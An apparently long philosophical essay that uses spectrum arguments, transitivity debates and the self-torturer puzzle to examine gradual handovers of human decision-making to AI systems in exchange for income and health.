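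Most of the trades look easy to accept. A country whose people make 61% of the decisions differs little from one whose people make 60%, and an extra year of health for everyone is an enormous benefit. But someone who would accept that trade might well refuse to go straight from State 100 to State 1. Such a person is inclined to believe three things:

- Every trade is good, so each state is better than the one before it.
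- State 1 is worse than State 100.
- "Better than" is transitive.

These claims can't all be true. State 98 is better than State 99, which is better than State 100, so by transitivity State 98 is better than State 100. State 97 is better than State 98, so it is better than State 100 too. After 98 inferences of this kind, State 1 is better than State 100, which contradicts the claim that State 1 is worse. The earlier proof that no run of good steps can end badly doesn't settle the dispute, because that proof relies on transitivity.

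The agency version is easier to consider than the pain version because nobody has to imagine a life of millions of years, but it is weaker in other ways. People are likely to disagree about State 1 more than they do about torture, and someone who cares little about government might be content with it. The steps are also unequal. People give up a hundredth of their remaining decisions between State 100 and State 99 but half of them between State 2 and State 1, and they could reasonably refuse that last step while accepting all the others. A series in which people give up 5% of their remaining share each time avoids this problem, because every step is the same proportionate loss, and their share still falls below 1% after 90 steps.

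### Temkin's case for giving up transitivity

Temkin contrasts two views of value. On the *internal aspects view*, how good a state is depends only on what that state is like. Each state could in principle have a score, as the council's states did, and the state with the higher score is better. "Better than" is therefore transitive on this view.

On the *essentially comparative view*, the factors relevant to judging a state may depend on which state we compare it with. When two pains have nearly the same intensity, most people roughly multiply intensity by duration and judge the longer pain worse. When one pain is torture and the other is a mosquito bite, they stop multiplying, because the torture would devastate part of a life and the bites would barely affect it. We may change standards in the same way when comparing states in the agency series. People govern themselves to much the same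 extent in States 60 and 59, so we compare those states by income or health. States 100 and 1 differ in whether people govern themselves at all, and it is natural to think that no income makes up for losing self-government.

Changing standards in this way need not be a contradiction. In *Reply to Horta* (2014), Temkin points out that neither standard applies to the comparisons the other covers. The conclusion also isn't odd if the relation isn't transitive, just as John can love Mary, and Mary can love Tim, without John loving Tim.

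We could instead use one standard throughout and accept that enough mosquito bites are worse than two years of torture. Some utilitarians accept this, but Temkin thinks very few people can. He also argues that if we always add up benefits and harms, giving enough people one lick of a lollipop would be worth an innocent person's suffering years of agony followed by a slow, lonely death.

Giving up transitivity also causes problems. Expected utility theory, which underlies much of economics and game theory, assumes it. We also rely on it whenever we choose among several things by comparing them in pairs. Someone choosing among seven cars can test two, drop the worse one, test the winner against a third, and finish after six comparisons. This is safe only if no later car can beat the current winner while being worse than a car the buyer has already dropped. Stepwise evaluation works the same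 way. Once people accept State 99, they stop considering State 100, and nobody compares it with State 1. If Temkin's argument succeeds, people could judge every step correctly and still not have shown that the series was worth completing, so judging each step more carefully wouldn't help.

Temkin used to claim that spectrum arguments show that transitivity is false. He now claims only that we can't keep all the beliefs that generate these arguments. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who saves each one as it falls by letting go of another.

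*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity* attributes the circle partly to similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut people use when two options are similar in one respect and differ in another. They ignore the first respect and decide by the second. Someone who takes this shortcut with the agency series will ignore the loss of one percentage point 99 times in a row. Temkin thinks the change of standard may reveal something about value, but on this account it is a mistake, and one that is easy to make when the offers come one at a time.

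### Whether comparative value is enough to break transitivity

Handfield (2016), in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that the essentially comparative view supports much less than Temkin supposes. Handfield invents a relation in which one person is "more fleepish" than another if they are at least two inches taller, and otherwise the two are unranked. We can't give each person a fleepishness score that settles every comparison, but the relation is still transitive. Someone 74 inches tall is more fleepish than someone 72 inches tall, who is more fleepish than someone 70 inches tall, and the first is also more fleepish than the last. So even if states have no scores of their own, "better than" might still be transitive.

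Another of Handfield's invented comparisons, "more ertnog than", is closer to the agency series. If two people's heights differ by two inches or more, the taller one is more ertnog; otherwise, the heavier one is. Suppose Ann is 70 inches tall and weighs 180 pounds, Bob is 71 inches and 170 pounds, and Cal is 72 inches and 160 pounds. Ann is more ertnog than Bob by weight, Bob is more ertnog than Cal by weight, and Cal is more ertnog than Ann by height. These results form a circle, although each depends only on the two people being compared. If agency matters only when two states differ in it by a lot, "better than" could form a circle for the same reason, even if nothing outside the two states affected their value.

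Muñoz's *Sources of Transitivity* shows that "better than" can form a cycle even when the scores being compared stay fixed. Three philosophers receive scores for depth, elegance and funniness. Dina gets 10, 0 and 1, Ellie gets 5, 2 and 0, and Fumi gets 0, 1 and 2. If the better philosopher is the one who wins on most criteria, Dina beats Ellie, Ellie beats Fumi, and Fumi beats Dina. Muñoz doesn't recommend this rule, because it ignores how much anyone wins by. But a council would be using it if it approved every change that scored better on most items of a checklist, and it could end up back where it started without changing any of its judgments.

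Handfield's main objection is that Temkin's examples don't violate transitivity in the ordinary sense, because the available options change between comparisons. A violation requires a ranking that runs in a circle while the options stay the same. Temkin sometimes suggests that the value of a state depends on which other options are available. If so, "State 99 is better than State 100" means "better when these are the only two options", and "State 1 is worse than State 100" is about a different pair of options. Handfield thinks that transitivity within a fixed set of options is the kind that matters for choice, since it guarantees that at least one option is no worse than any other.

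Temkin treats both possibilities as failures of transitivity, because in either case we can't assume that a verdict from one decision holds in the next. This seems the right worry about the agency series. The people of State 100 may think they are choosing only between State 100 and State 99. But if accepting State 99 will bring an offer of State 98, and then of State 97, they have more than two options, and the verdict that was correct for two may not hold when there are a hundred.

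### Whether the meaning of "better" settles the question

As Temkin and Nebel report his view, the philosopher John Broome thinks "better than" is transitive because transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives. If one building is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, we know without measuring that the first is taller than the third. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", just as "taller than" is the comparative of "tall". On this view, someone who ranks three things in a circle, with each better than the next and the last better than the first, has misused the word "better", and examples about torture can't show otherwise.

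Temkin grants that Broome may use the word this way. But there is another use, on which one state is better than another if, from an impartial perspective, we have most reason to rank it as more desirable. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what reasons there are, not on a fact about English. Nebel objects that spectrum arguments are about "better than", so their defenders must explain what the phrase means in their premises. This is a fair demand, but Temkin has at least begun to meet it. People deciding whether to hand over their government need to know what they have most reason to choose, and they can ask that without using the word "better" if Broome is right about what it means.

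### Mixing good and bad experiences

Nebel's own argument against the circle doesn't assume transitivity. It uses a series of 26 lives, A to Z, that contain both pleasure and pain. Life A has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. Compared with the life before it, each later life has slightly more intense pleasure that lasts half as long and slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long. Life Z has three years of ecstasy and 33.5 million years of mild pain.

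The usual judgments about neighbouring lives imply that each life is worse than the one before, since the pleasure has become much shorter and the pain much longer. The usual judgments about distant lives imply that A is bad, because of the agony, and that Z is good, because of the ecstasy. Nebel adds the principle that whatever is worse than something bad is also bad. Life A is bad and B is worse than A, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too, and the same reasoning continues to Z, which contradicts the judgment that Z is good.

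Anyone who wants to keep the circle has to either reject Nebel's principle or hold that nothing is good or bad. Nebel finds the latter absurd, given what some of these lives contain. The principle has a counterpart for good things, which is just as hard to reject. If we have strong reasons to want one outcome and even stronger reasons to want a second, it is hard to see how we could lack strong reasons to want the second.

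Temkin has questioned the general pattern behind such principles with an example about hair. If we make the hair on a hairy head slightly less evenly distributed but add much more of it, the head seems hairier. After enough of these changes, the head has a bald spot six inches across and seems bald, even though each change made it hairier. Nebel replies that if the amount of hair counts towards being hairier, it should also count towards being hairy. Perhaps "hairy" is too loose a word to settle the matter. "Bad" is more tightly connected to what we have reason to avoid, and Nebel's principle is very hard to give up when applied to badness.

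Nebel's principles also limit what a critic can claim about the agency series. Suppose that State 100 is good and that every trade is an improvement. Whatever is better than something good is good, so State 99 is good, and so is every state after it, down to State 1. If the critic insists that State 1 is bad, then State 2 is bad because it is worse, and so is every state back to State 100. A critic who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade and still hold that State 1 is worse than State 100, but a critic who believes that a good society has turned into a bad one has to object to at least one of the trades.

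### The money pump

The traditional argument for transitive preferences is the *money pump*, a series of trades that drains money from anyone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose the people in the agency series prefer each state to the one before it, but prefer State 1 to State 100. A trader charges each of them $10 per trade, little enough that every trade still seems worthwhile.

| Trade | From | To | Reason to accept | Fees paid so far |
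|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 100 | State 99 | 10% more income | $10 |
| 2 | State 99 | State 98 | A year of healthy life | $20 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 99 | State 2 | State 1 | 10% more income | $990 |
| 100 | State 1 | State 100 | Self-government | $1,000 |

After the last trade, they have the government, incomes and health they began with, but each is $1,000 poorer. The trader can then offer them State 99 again. If nobody offers the trade back to State 100, they avoid the cycle but stay in State 1, which they consider worse than where they started.

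Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, discusses how Temkin and Rachels answer the money pump argument. Temkin replies that the argument shows only that it is sometimes irrational *both* to keep such preferences *and* to go on acting on them. Rachels says that a rational person would refuse to trade because one might as well put dollar bills down the garbage disposal, which is also why the trading looks irrational.

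Handfield responds that both of them need to give a rule for when to stop. A person who always takes the better of the options in front of them will pay the trader every time. Temkin can fairly say that this is a poor rule anyway, since anybody who followed it would never accept a short-term loss, such as giving up smoking, for a long-term gain. A more sensible rule is to look at everything you could end up with and choose something that no other option beats. But in a circle, every option is worse than some other option, so this rule offers no guidance. Someone following it in the pain series might pick at random and get the torture, which is absurd and especially awkward for an argument that depends on how terrible torture is.

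Handfield would sooner doubt that every step is an improvement in the way the argument requires. Judging that torture is worse than mosquito bites takes one comparison between very different things, but judging that every step is an improvement takes many comparisons, any of which could be wrong. The agency series needs 99 of them. If someone were 99% sure that each trade was good, and the chances of error were independent, they should be only about 37% sure that all 99 were good, since 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. The chances are probably not independent, because whatever makes us right or wrong about one trade is likely to affect our judgment of neighbouring trades, so the true figure could be much higher. But the calculation shows how someone can have good reason to accept each trade and no good reason to believe that all 99 are improvements.

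### Choosing from the whole spectrum

Suppose the ranking really is circular, and the people of the country may choose any state, once and for all. Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, argues that giving up transitivity doesn't help them choose. It lets them keep their verdicts about pairs of states, but they are choosing among all the states at once.

Horta considers six ways of choosing from the pain series, and each has a counterpart here. The people could let income and health decide every comparison, and choose State 1. They could let agency decide every comparison, and choose State 100. They could follow expected utility theory, which assumes transitivity, and conclude from the 99 good trades that they were wrong to think State 1 worse than State 100. They could set a minimum share of decisions to keep, say 60%, and choose State 60. They could find the strongest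 preference between neighbours in the circle, presumably the one for State 100 over State 1, and choose State 100. Or they could declare some state the best without giving a reason.

Horta's *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* concludes that the solutions to the global choice don't depend on whether we accept transitivity. None of these answers requires giving it up, and some are harder to defend without it. The answer based on the strongest preference treats State 1 and State 100 as neighbours. Horta argues that if there is no overall ranking, it is unclear why the relevant rival to State 100 should be State 1 instead of State 2 or State 3. The one answer open only to those who reject transitivity is that there is no fact about which state is best. Horta finds this odd, since it amounts to saying that the problem has no solution or that we can't find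 it.

Temkin largely agrees that rejecting transitivity won't tell anyone what to choose, but denies that this makes transitivity true. There may be no best option, even if we want one. He compares the situation to that of a mother who can save either of her two children but not both. She has compelling reasons to save each, which don't cancel out, and she certainly has reason not to let both die. In the same way, the people of the country might have good reason to rule out some states even if they can't identify a best one.

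They still have to make a decision, and most of them would probably find a minimum share attractive. This answer has a problem that Horta points out for the pain series. If State 60 is the best, it must be better than both State 61 and State 59, although the reasons for moving from 61 to 60 look just like the reasons for moving from 60 to 59. Whether or not people keep transitivity, they have to explain why they accept one trade and refuse the next. Those who give it up but still believe that every trade is an improvement must also explain why they are stopping at a state they consider worse than the next one.

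## Ways to keep "better than" transitive

Someone who keeps transitivity and still thinks State 1 is worse than State 100 has to say that at least one of the 99 trades was not an improvement, and explain why. Philosophers have given several explanations, and these lead to different advice about which handovers to refuse.

### When compensation runs out

Perhaps gains gradually lose the power to make up for losses. Suppose the value of a state is

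*V* = *a* + ½ · *w*/(1 + *w*),

where *a* is people's agency, which falls from 1 towards 0 as they hand over decisions, and *w* is their wealth, which starts at 0 and can grow without limit. As wealth grows, *w*/(1 + *w*) gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it, so wealth always adds less than 0.5. The value at the start is 1. If each handover lowers agency by 0.01, people need this much wealth to get back to a value of 1:

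| Handovers so far | Agency left | Wealth needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 48 | 0.52 | 24 |
| 49 | 0.51 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.50 | No amount is enough |

Wealth can make up for at most 49 of these drops, but it can always make up for some smaller drop. After 49 handovers, people with a wealth of 49 could give up another 0.005 of their agency for a wealth of just over 99, then 0.0025 for just over 199, and so on. They could keep accepting improvements forever without their agency ever falling to 0.5.

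Voorhoeve and Binmore raise this kind of objection to Temkin and Rachels in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*. In Zeno's paradox, Achilles seems unable to catch a tortoise, because each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved a little further on. There are endlessly many such moments, but they all come before he catches it. Similarly, an endless series of improvements may never get from torture to mosquito bites, or from State 100 to State 1. A series that never gets there can't conflict with our judgment about the two ends.

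Carlson replies that the objection runs together two claims. Applied to agency, they are:

- In every state, there is *some* loss of agency small enough for wealth to make up for.
- There is a *fixed* loss of agency, such as 0.01, that wealth can make up for in every state.

Under the formula, the claim about some loss is true, but the claim about a fixed loss is false. Only the second claim guarantees that the series reaches its end, since 99 drops of 0.01 bring agency from 1 to 0.01. Carlson finds the pain version of the second claim as plausible as that of the first. He adds that the endless series requires infinitely many distinguishable levels of pain, which is hard to believe. Similarly, a council with 100 matters to decide can't keep handing over half of what it handed over last time.

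So the comparison with Zeno doesn't refute spectrum arguments, but a ceiling on what wealth can add still might. Where the series turns bad depends on how high the ceiling is. If wealth could add at most 0.3, it would make up for 29 drops. If it could add at most 2, it would make up for all of them, and State 1 could be better than State 100. Nobody has measured the ceiling. A ceiling seems likely for income, because people who are already a hundred times richer than they were have little left to buy. It is less obvious that the forty-ninth extra year of healthy life is worth much less than the first.

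On this explanation, people should accept early handovers and refuse late ones. They also get a warning sign, because the extra wealth needed to make up for a handover rises from 0.02 for the first to 25 for the forty-ninth. But if each handover brings the same percentage raise, handovers can start making people worse off long before the ceiling. Suppose people start with a wealth of 1, and each handover makes them 10% richer. The first nine are improvements. The tenth adds about 0.0098 of value and takes away 0.01, so they should refuse it, but few people would notice a shortfall of 0.0002.

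### Losses that no gain can match

A more ambitious explanation is that agency ranks above wealth. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, calls the loss of autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate". Krook imagines an AI system that acts in humanity's best interests and still puts everyone under a kind of conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone who can't make decisions in their own interest. The main argument draws on the history of American slavery, whose defenders claimed that slaves were happy and that food and shelter made up for their lost freedom. Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

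Douglass's answer shows that the slaves never received the happiness that was supposed to compensate them, not that real happiness would have been too little. To test Krook's claim, we have to imagine townspeople who are truly content and ask whether they have still lost more than they gained. Pettit's kindly master suggests that they may have. But that example involves the loss of almost all autonomy, and nobody thinks that handing over decisions about the library's opening hours is a harm beyond compensation. Krook also expects that people will come to find it illogical to keep making decisions that machines make better. If both of Krook's claims are right, we are back at the original puzzle, in which each handover looks sensible on its results but no result makes up for the combined loss.

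Philosophers call this kind of rank *superiority*. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, begin with a pair of goods that lack it. Someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen will presumably change their mind if we add enough days in Copenhagen. Superior goods don't allow this, and one of their examples is the view that no amount of trivial pleasure can outweigh the loss of one's autonomy. They define two relations:

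- One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other.
- One good is *weakly superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other.

Suppose that a century in which people make all their own decisions is better than any number of years in which they make 1% of them. Years at 100% are then at least weakly superior to years at 1%. Years at 100%, 99%, 98% and so on down to 1% form a finite series. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that in any finite series like this, some member must be weakly superior to the next, as long as "at least as good as" is transitive and ranks every pair of options.

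The proof starts with any share between 100% and 1%, such as 60%. If no number of years at 60% is at least as good as the century at 100%, then 100% is weakly superior to 60%. If some number is, such as a thousand years, then those thousand years are also better than any number of years at 1%, because the century is, so 60% is weakly superior to 1%. Either way, the superiority holds across a shorter stretch of the series. Repeating the argument on that stretch eventually leaves two neighbours, one weakly superior to the other.

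Suppose those neighbours are 60% and 59%. Then some limited period at 60%, perhaps ten thousand years, is better than any number of years at 59%, even a billion. This is awkward, because superiority seemed believable only when the two states were far apart.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz see two ways to respond. We can stop believing in superiority, or we can stop assuming that it involves an enormous difference in value. They show that the second makes sense with an example in which two weak superiorities add up to a strong one. The first units of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and every further unit adds half as much as the one before, so the totals stay below 10, 6 and 4 however many units we have. The best good is strongly superior to the worst, because a single unit of it (5) is worth more than any amount of the worst. But each good is only weakly superior to the next. Enough of the middle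 good is worth more than one unit of the best, and enough of the worst is worth more than one unit of the middle, but two units of the best (7.5) are worth more than any amount of the middle, and two units of the middle (4.5) are worth more than any amount of the worst.

The formula for agency and wealth behaves the same way if we count wealth instead of units. Full agency with no wealth is better than half the agency with any amount of wealth. Each level of agency is only weakly superior to the level 0.01 below it, since people at the higher level need a wealth of 49 to be better off than anyone at the lower level could be. For people who are equally wealthy, the two levels differ by only 0.01. So superiority between neighbouring levels doesn't have to be mysterious. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it harder to accept for pleasures of nearly equal intensity than for theories on which several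 different things make a life go well. Those theories often count autonomy as one of these things.

This way out depends on how the parts of a whole combine. Suppose that replacing one part with something at least as good never makes any whole worse. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato 2026) proves that under this condition, even weak superiority between the ends of a series implies *strong* superiority between two neighbours. A single year at 60% could then be better than any number of years at 59%, which is much harder to believe. There is some reason to doubt that the condition holds for agency. Control over bus routes may be worth more than control over school meals to a council with no other powers, but less to a council that already controls building permits, because bus routes and permits both influence where people live.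 It is less clear whether the condition fails for years as well as for powers.

If every loss of agency outranks every gain, people should refuse every handover, including the first one and GPS, which hardly anyone believes. If only a large loss outranks every gain, they can confidently refuse the completed series, but they have little guidance about where to stop. The exception is again a handover that changes something definite, such as whether voters can cancel the contracts. People can comfortably call the state before that handover superior to the state after it.

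### Small gains for many people and a large loss for one

In the agency series everyone gains and loses alike, but many real handovers affect people unequally. An automated benefits system might save each taxpayer a few dollars and leave one claimant with nobody to appeal to. *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve, 2013) describes a principle for such cases. Each person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim, and we should satisfy the greatest total of claims that count.

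Suppose we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, 10,000 people of a considerable impairment, or several billion people of a very slight one. If only two of these options are available at a time, the principle may require us to choose the 10,000 over the one, the billions over the 10,000, and the one over the billions. Voorhoeve argues that these choices aren't circular, because curing the billions while someone dies is a different outcome from curing them when nobody's life is at stake. Once we describe the outcomes this fully, the ranking is transitive, and if all three cures are available we should choose the 10,000.

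On this principle, a council should refuse the benefits system no matter how many taxpayers would each save a few dollars. The council's confidence in refusing depends on how firmly it believes that such small claims don't count. Voorhoeve knew of only one relevant survey, in which a minority of respondents accepted both parts of the pattern. He also mentions research showing that people tend to undervalue saving large numbers of people. The principle has an unwelcome consequence when decisions come in a series. Once the claimant has permanently lost the right to appeal, nobody can save it, so that claim no longer competes with the taxpayers' claims, and their next small savings may count.

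### Whether the trades are a sorites after all

Temkin denies that spectrum arguments are disguised sorites arguments. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, constructs a spectrum argument that certainly is one. In his example, one pleasure *outdoes* another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. The sequence starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure is slightly less intense and lasts twice as long. Each seems to outdo the one before it. But the last is barely noticeable and never ecstatic, so it can't outdo the first.

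If two neighbouring intensities are both ecstatic, or neither is, the longer pleasure outdoes the shorter one. If the more intense pleasure is ecstatic and the other isn't, no extra length makes the other one better. So the claim that every step produces a pleasure that outdoes the last is equivalent to a tolerance premise, that a slight drop in intensity never turns an ecstatic pleasure into one that isn't. Whatever solves the sorites for "ecstatic" therefore also solves this spectrum argument.

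The agency series has its own version. Say that one state outdoes another if its people have more income or health and no less of either, and it doesn't lack self-government that the other has. Each trade seems to lead to a state that outdoes the last, but State 1 doesn't outdo State 100. Suppose again that there are 40 acceptable definitions of self-government, each placing its end at a different trade from the 31st to the 70th. State 59 outdoes State 60 on 39 of the 40. After four consecutive trades in this range, the resulting state outdoes the starting one on 36 definitions, and after all forty trades it does so on none. Thomas suggests that we believe each step because it is nearly true, but the shortfalls add up, as they do for degree theorists.

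Thomas doesn't claim that "better than" means the same as "outdoes", or that vagueness explains every spectrum argument. But each spectrum argument produces a sorites of its own. Call a share of decisions *repayable* if some amount of income and health would make a state with that share better than State 100. A share of 99% seems repayable. If one share is repayable, the next one down seems to be too, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that 1% is repayable. The usual reasons for distinguishing spectrum arguments from sorites arguments don't block this diagnosis. Parfit, for example, pointed out that each step in a spectrum argument is supposed to be an improvement. But the steps in the argument about "outdoes" are also improvements of a sort, and that argument is still a sorites.

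On this account, people can be confident that at least one trade in the middle of the series was not clearly an improvement, but they have almost no basis for objecting to any particular trade.

### A slight loss that makes a radical difference

One of Pummer's two replies to the appeal to vagueness extends the contrast between heaps and betterness to a pile of sand that gets flatter as it gains grains. At some point the pile becomes so flat that no number of extra grains would make it heapier than a good cone. Where that happens may only be a matter of how we describe the pile, but whether some income could make a state at 60% better than State 100 is a real question. Pummer accepts that the answer may be unsettled, as it may be unsettled whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow.

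The other reply is that refusing a trade leads to hypersensitivity, a radical difference that results from a slight one. Pummer's argument is about the size of a population and its quality of life, but it carries over to agency and income. Suppose that people who make 60% of their decisions and have a comfortable income should refuse to go down to 59% for any income whatever. Compare three states:

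| State | Share of decisions | Income |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | Vast |
| Y | 59% | Vast |
| Z | 60% | Comfortable |

If vast wealth is radically better than comfort, X is radically better than Z. But Y isn't better than Z, because no income makes up for the drop to 59%. X and Y differ by only one decision in a hundred, yet that difference cancels the whole advantage of vast wealth.

Pummer also defines hypersensitivity without relying on the words "slight" and "radical". There is some hypersensitivity whenever one difference affects value at least as much as any number of other differences combined, even though it is no bigger than any one of the others. Here, one percentage point of agency would count for at least as much as any number of raises.

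Saying that the location of the break is vague doesn't help. Pummer imagines a hundred possible worlds that are identical in every natural respect, yet ninety-nine are very good and one isn't good at all. This would be no less strange if it were indeterminate which world was the exception.

The argument is weaker if the value of wealth has a ceiling. In the earlier formula, people with a wealth of 49 could gain less than 0.01 from any amount of further wealth, so X would be only slightly better than Z, and a loss of 0.01 could easily cancel that advantage. Pummer similarly says that adding grains of sand to a nearly flat layer may not make it heapier at all. So a defender of vagueness has reason to accept the ceiling too. But if extra years of healthy life keep their full value, refusing to trade agency for them still produces hypersensitivity.

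Pummer also excludes cases in which a small change causes larger ones. Removing a brick from the middle of a building, unlike removing the top one, may bring the building down. A handover that removes the last person able to run the water supply is like removing the middle brick, and people can confidently refuse it without committing themselves to anything strange.

### States that are neither better, worse nor equal

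All these explanations are compatible with the view that any two states can be ranked, which some philosophers deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports a definition on which two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone choosing between two careers may think that neither is better, and still think so after one employer adds $100 to the salary. If the careers had been equally good, the extra $100 would have made that one better.

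Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, holds that such options can still be compared. They are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Somewhere in a spectrum, each state in a zone is only on a par with the one before. The chain of improvements breaks there, so transitivity no longer implies that the last state is better than the first. Chang considers a single break point implausible in a series with very fine steps. Chang claims parity has the advantage that a large gain can still compensate for a small loss at every step, presumably in the sense that the new state is no worse.

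If Chang is right, the proof that no run of good steps can end badly has an important limit. It requires each state to be *at least as good as* the one before, and a state that is on a par with another is not worse but isn't at least as good either. Suppose there are two reasonable ways of weighing a council's powers, and one outcome is better or worse than another only if both ways agree. The council hands over its budget and then its power to appoint staff. The net effects are:

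| Way of weighing | Handing over the budget | Handing over appointments | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of money matters most | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Control of staff matters most | +1 | −3 | −2 |

Neither handover makes the town worse off on both ways of weighing, but the two together do. The council can truthfully report that neither step made the town worse off, even though the town is worse off than at the start. This can happen even when "worse than" is transitive.

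Parity alone doesn't explain why the trades looked like improvements. Thomas objects that if State 59 is only on a par with State 60, it is unclear why we are tempted to call it better instead of worse. Thomas thinks vagueness can explain the temptation, because it may be nearly true that State 59 is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that some steps lead to something only *almost better*, a relation that isn't transitive. People who mistook "almost better" for "better" would wrongly judge every step in the series to be an improvement.

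A more serious problem is how much incommensurability the solution needs. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that incommensurability or vagueness can block the argument. But in the typical case, where the first state is radically worse or better than the last, the incommensurability or vagueness has to be "radical" as well. Suppose State 59 with a 10% raise is on a par with State 60. If a 50% raise would make it clearly better, someone could rebuild the series with 50% raises and restart the argument. So at some point no raise can be enough, even one that makes people a thousand times richer. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove similarly that, even if we stop assuming that every pair of options can be ranked, there must be two neighbours such that no amount of the second is *better* than some particular amount of the first.

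Parity doesn't remove the hypersensitivity either, since a state that is on a par with another isn't better than it. But Chang notes Pummer's point that even if every trade is an improvement, some state in the series must be better than State 100 while the next one isn't. This weakens the argument for giving up transitivity, because people who think "better than" goes in a circle also have a break to explain.

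On the parity view, people may accept or refuse any single handover inside the zone without making a mistake. They can be much more confident that State 1 is worse than State 100 than that any one of those handovers was wrong. Outside the zone, they should take the improvements. Nobody has shown where the zone begins, and Chang acknowledges that we may not always know.

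## When one person chooses every step: the self-torturer

Ranking the states in a series doesn't settle how to choose while moving through it. People who are sure that State 1 is worse than State 100 are still offered only one step at a time. In the best-known example of this problem, one person chooses every step, knows what is coming and can stop at any time.

### A dial with no way back

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a medical device that passes an electric current through the wearer's body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each setting raises the current by too little for the wearer to feel. A man agrees to wear it on these terms:

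- The dial starts at 0.
- At the start of each week he may try out and compare different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was.
- He may then stay put or advance by one setting, but he may never go back.
- Each advance earns him $10,000.

Quinn calls him the self-torturer. If he advances every week, he reaches the top setting after a little over 19 years, with $10 million and so much pain that he would return all the money to switch the device off. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that the pain needn't be very intense at any one moment to ruin his life, because it never stops.

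The self-torturer can't feel the difference between settings 0 and 1, so he prefers setting 1 and the $10,000. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000. But he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences run in a circle. Nobody can use him as a money pump, because he can never return to 0 and start again. There is no obvious place to break the circle. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore quotes Quinn's remark that no test could find the first setting the man likes less than 0.

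It is fairly clear that he should advance for a while, collect a good deal of money and stop before the pain gets bad. White asks how to explain this. If every advance looked sensible, what is wrong with going to 1,000? And how can it be reasonable to stop at 300, when 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more? According to the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, Duncan MacIntosh holds that someone who really has such preferences should go all the way up, since no advance leaves him worse off than he was just before it. Most others try to avoid this conclusion.

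Now suppose that Ruth has an AI assistant and hands it one more kind of decision every month. She starts with her bills and shopping, then hands over her travel plans and choice of doctor, and ends with where she works and whom she sees. There are 60 kinds of decision, and each handover saves her half an hour a week. After five years she has 30 extra free hours a week and decides almost nothing. She preferred each month's arrangement to the one before, but she would give up all 30 hours to have her old life back. To keep the comparison close, suppose for now that she can stop in any month but can't take back the kinds of decision she has already handed over.

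### Whether neighbouring settings really feel the same

In standard rational choice theory, a rational person has transitive preferences and chooses whatever they most prefer. Quinn thought that a self-torturer who followed the theory would end up at the top of the dial. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reply that the theory's defenders would instead tell him to revise his circular preferences, which they consider irrational.

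According to Portmore, Quinn thought this answer invited bad faith, because the question was what a man with these preferences should do. The man may also be unable to change them. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, add that calling the preferences irrational isn't enough. Most people would take a large sum for a tiny increase in pain and refuse any sum for a lifetime of agony, so a defender of the standard theory has to show what is wrong with these preferences.

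Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, look for the mistake in the claim that neighbouring settings feel the same. In their version, as Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, the self-torturer first tries the settings repeatedly, in different orders, and describes how each feels. The first and last settings get very different descriptions, so the frequency with which he uses some descriptions must change somewhere in between. At one setting he might say "slightly painful" in 96.3% of the trials and "moderately painful" in the rest, and at the next setting the milder description might drop to 96%. He can't feel the difference on a single occasion, but he has evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average.

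If the frequencies reflect how he will feel over time, a difference of only 0.3 percentage points means about half an hour more of the worse pain every week. Over 40 years that is roughly 1,050 hours, and he would be paid less than $10 for each. He may think this is fair for moderate pain, but at higher settings the hours he is paid for will be much more painful.

Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that neighbouring settings can't all feel the same to the self-torturer as he goes up the dial. If they did, setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0. They compare him to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage leave the reading unchanged, but one of them eventually changes it from 0 to 1. They allow that two settings might be indistinguishable when he compares only those two, perhaps because his memory of the first blends into his experience of the second.

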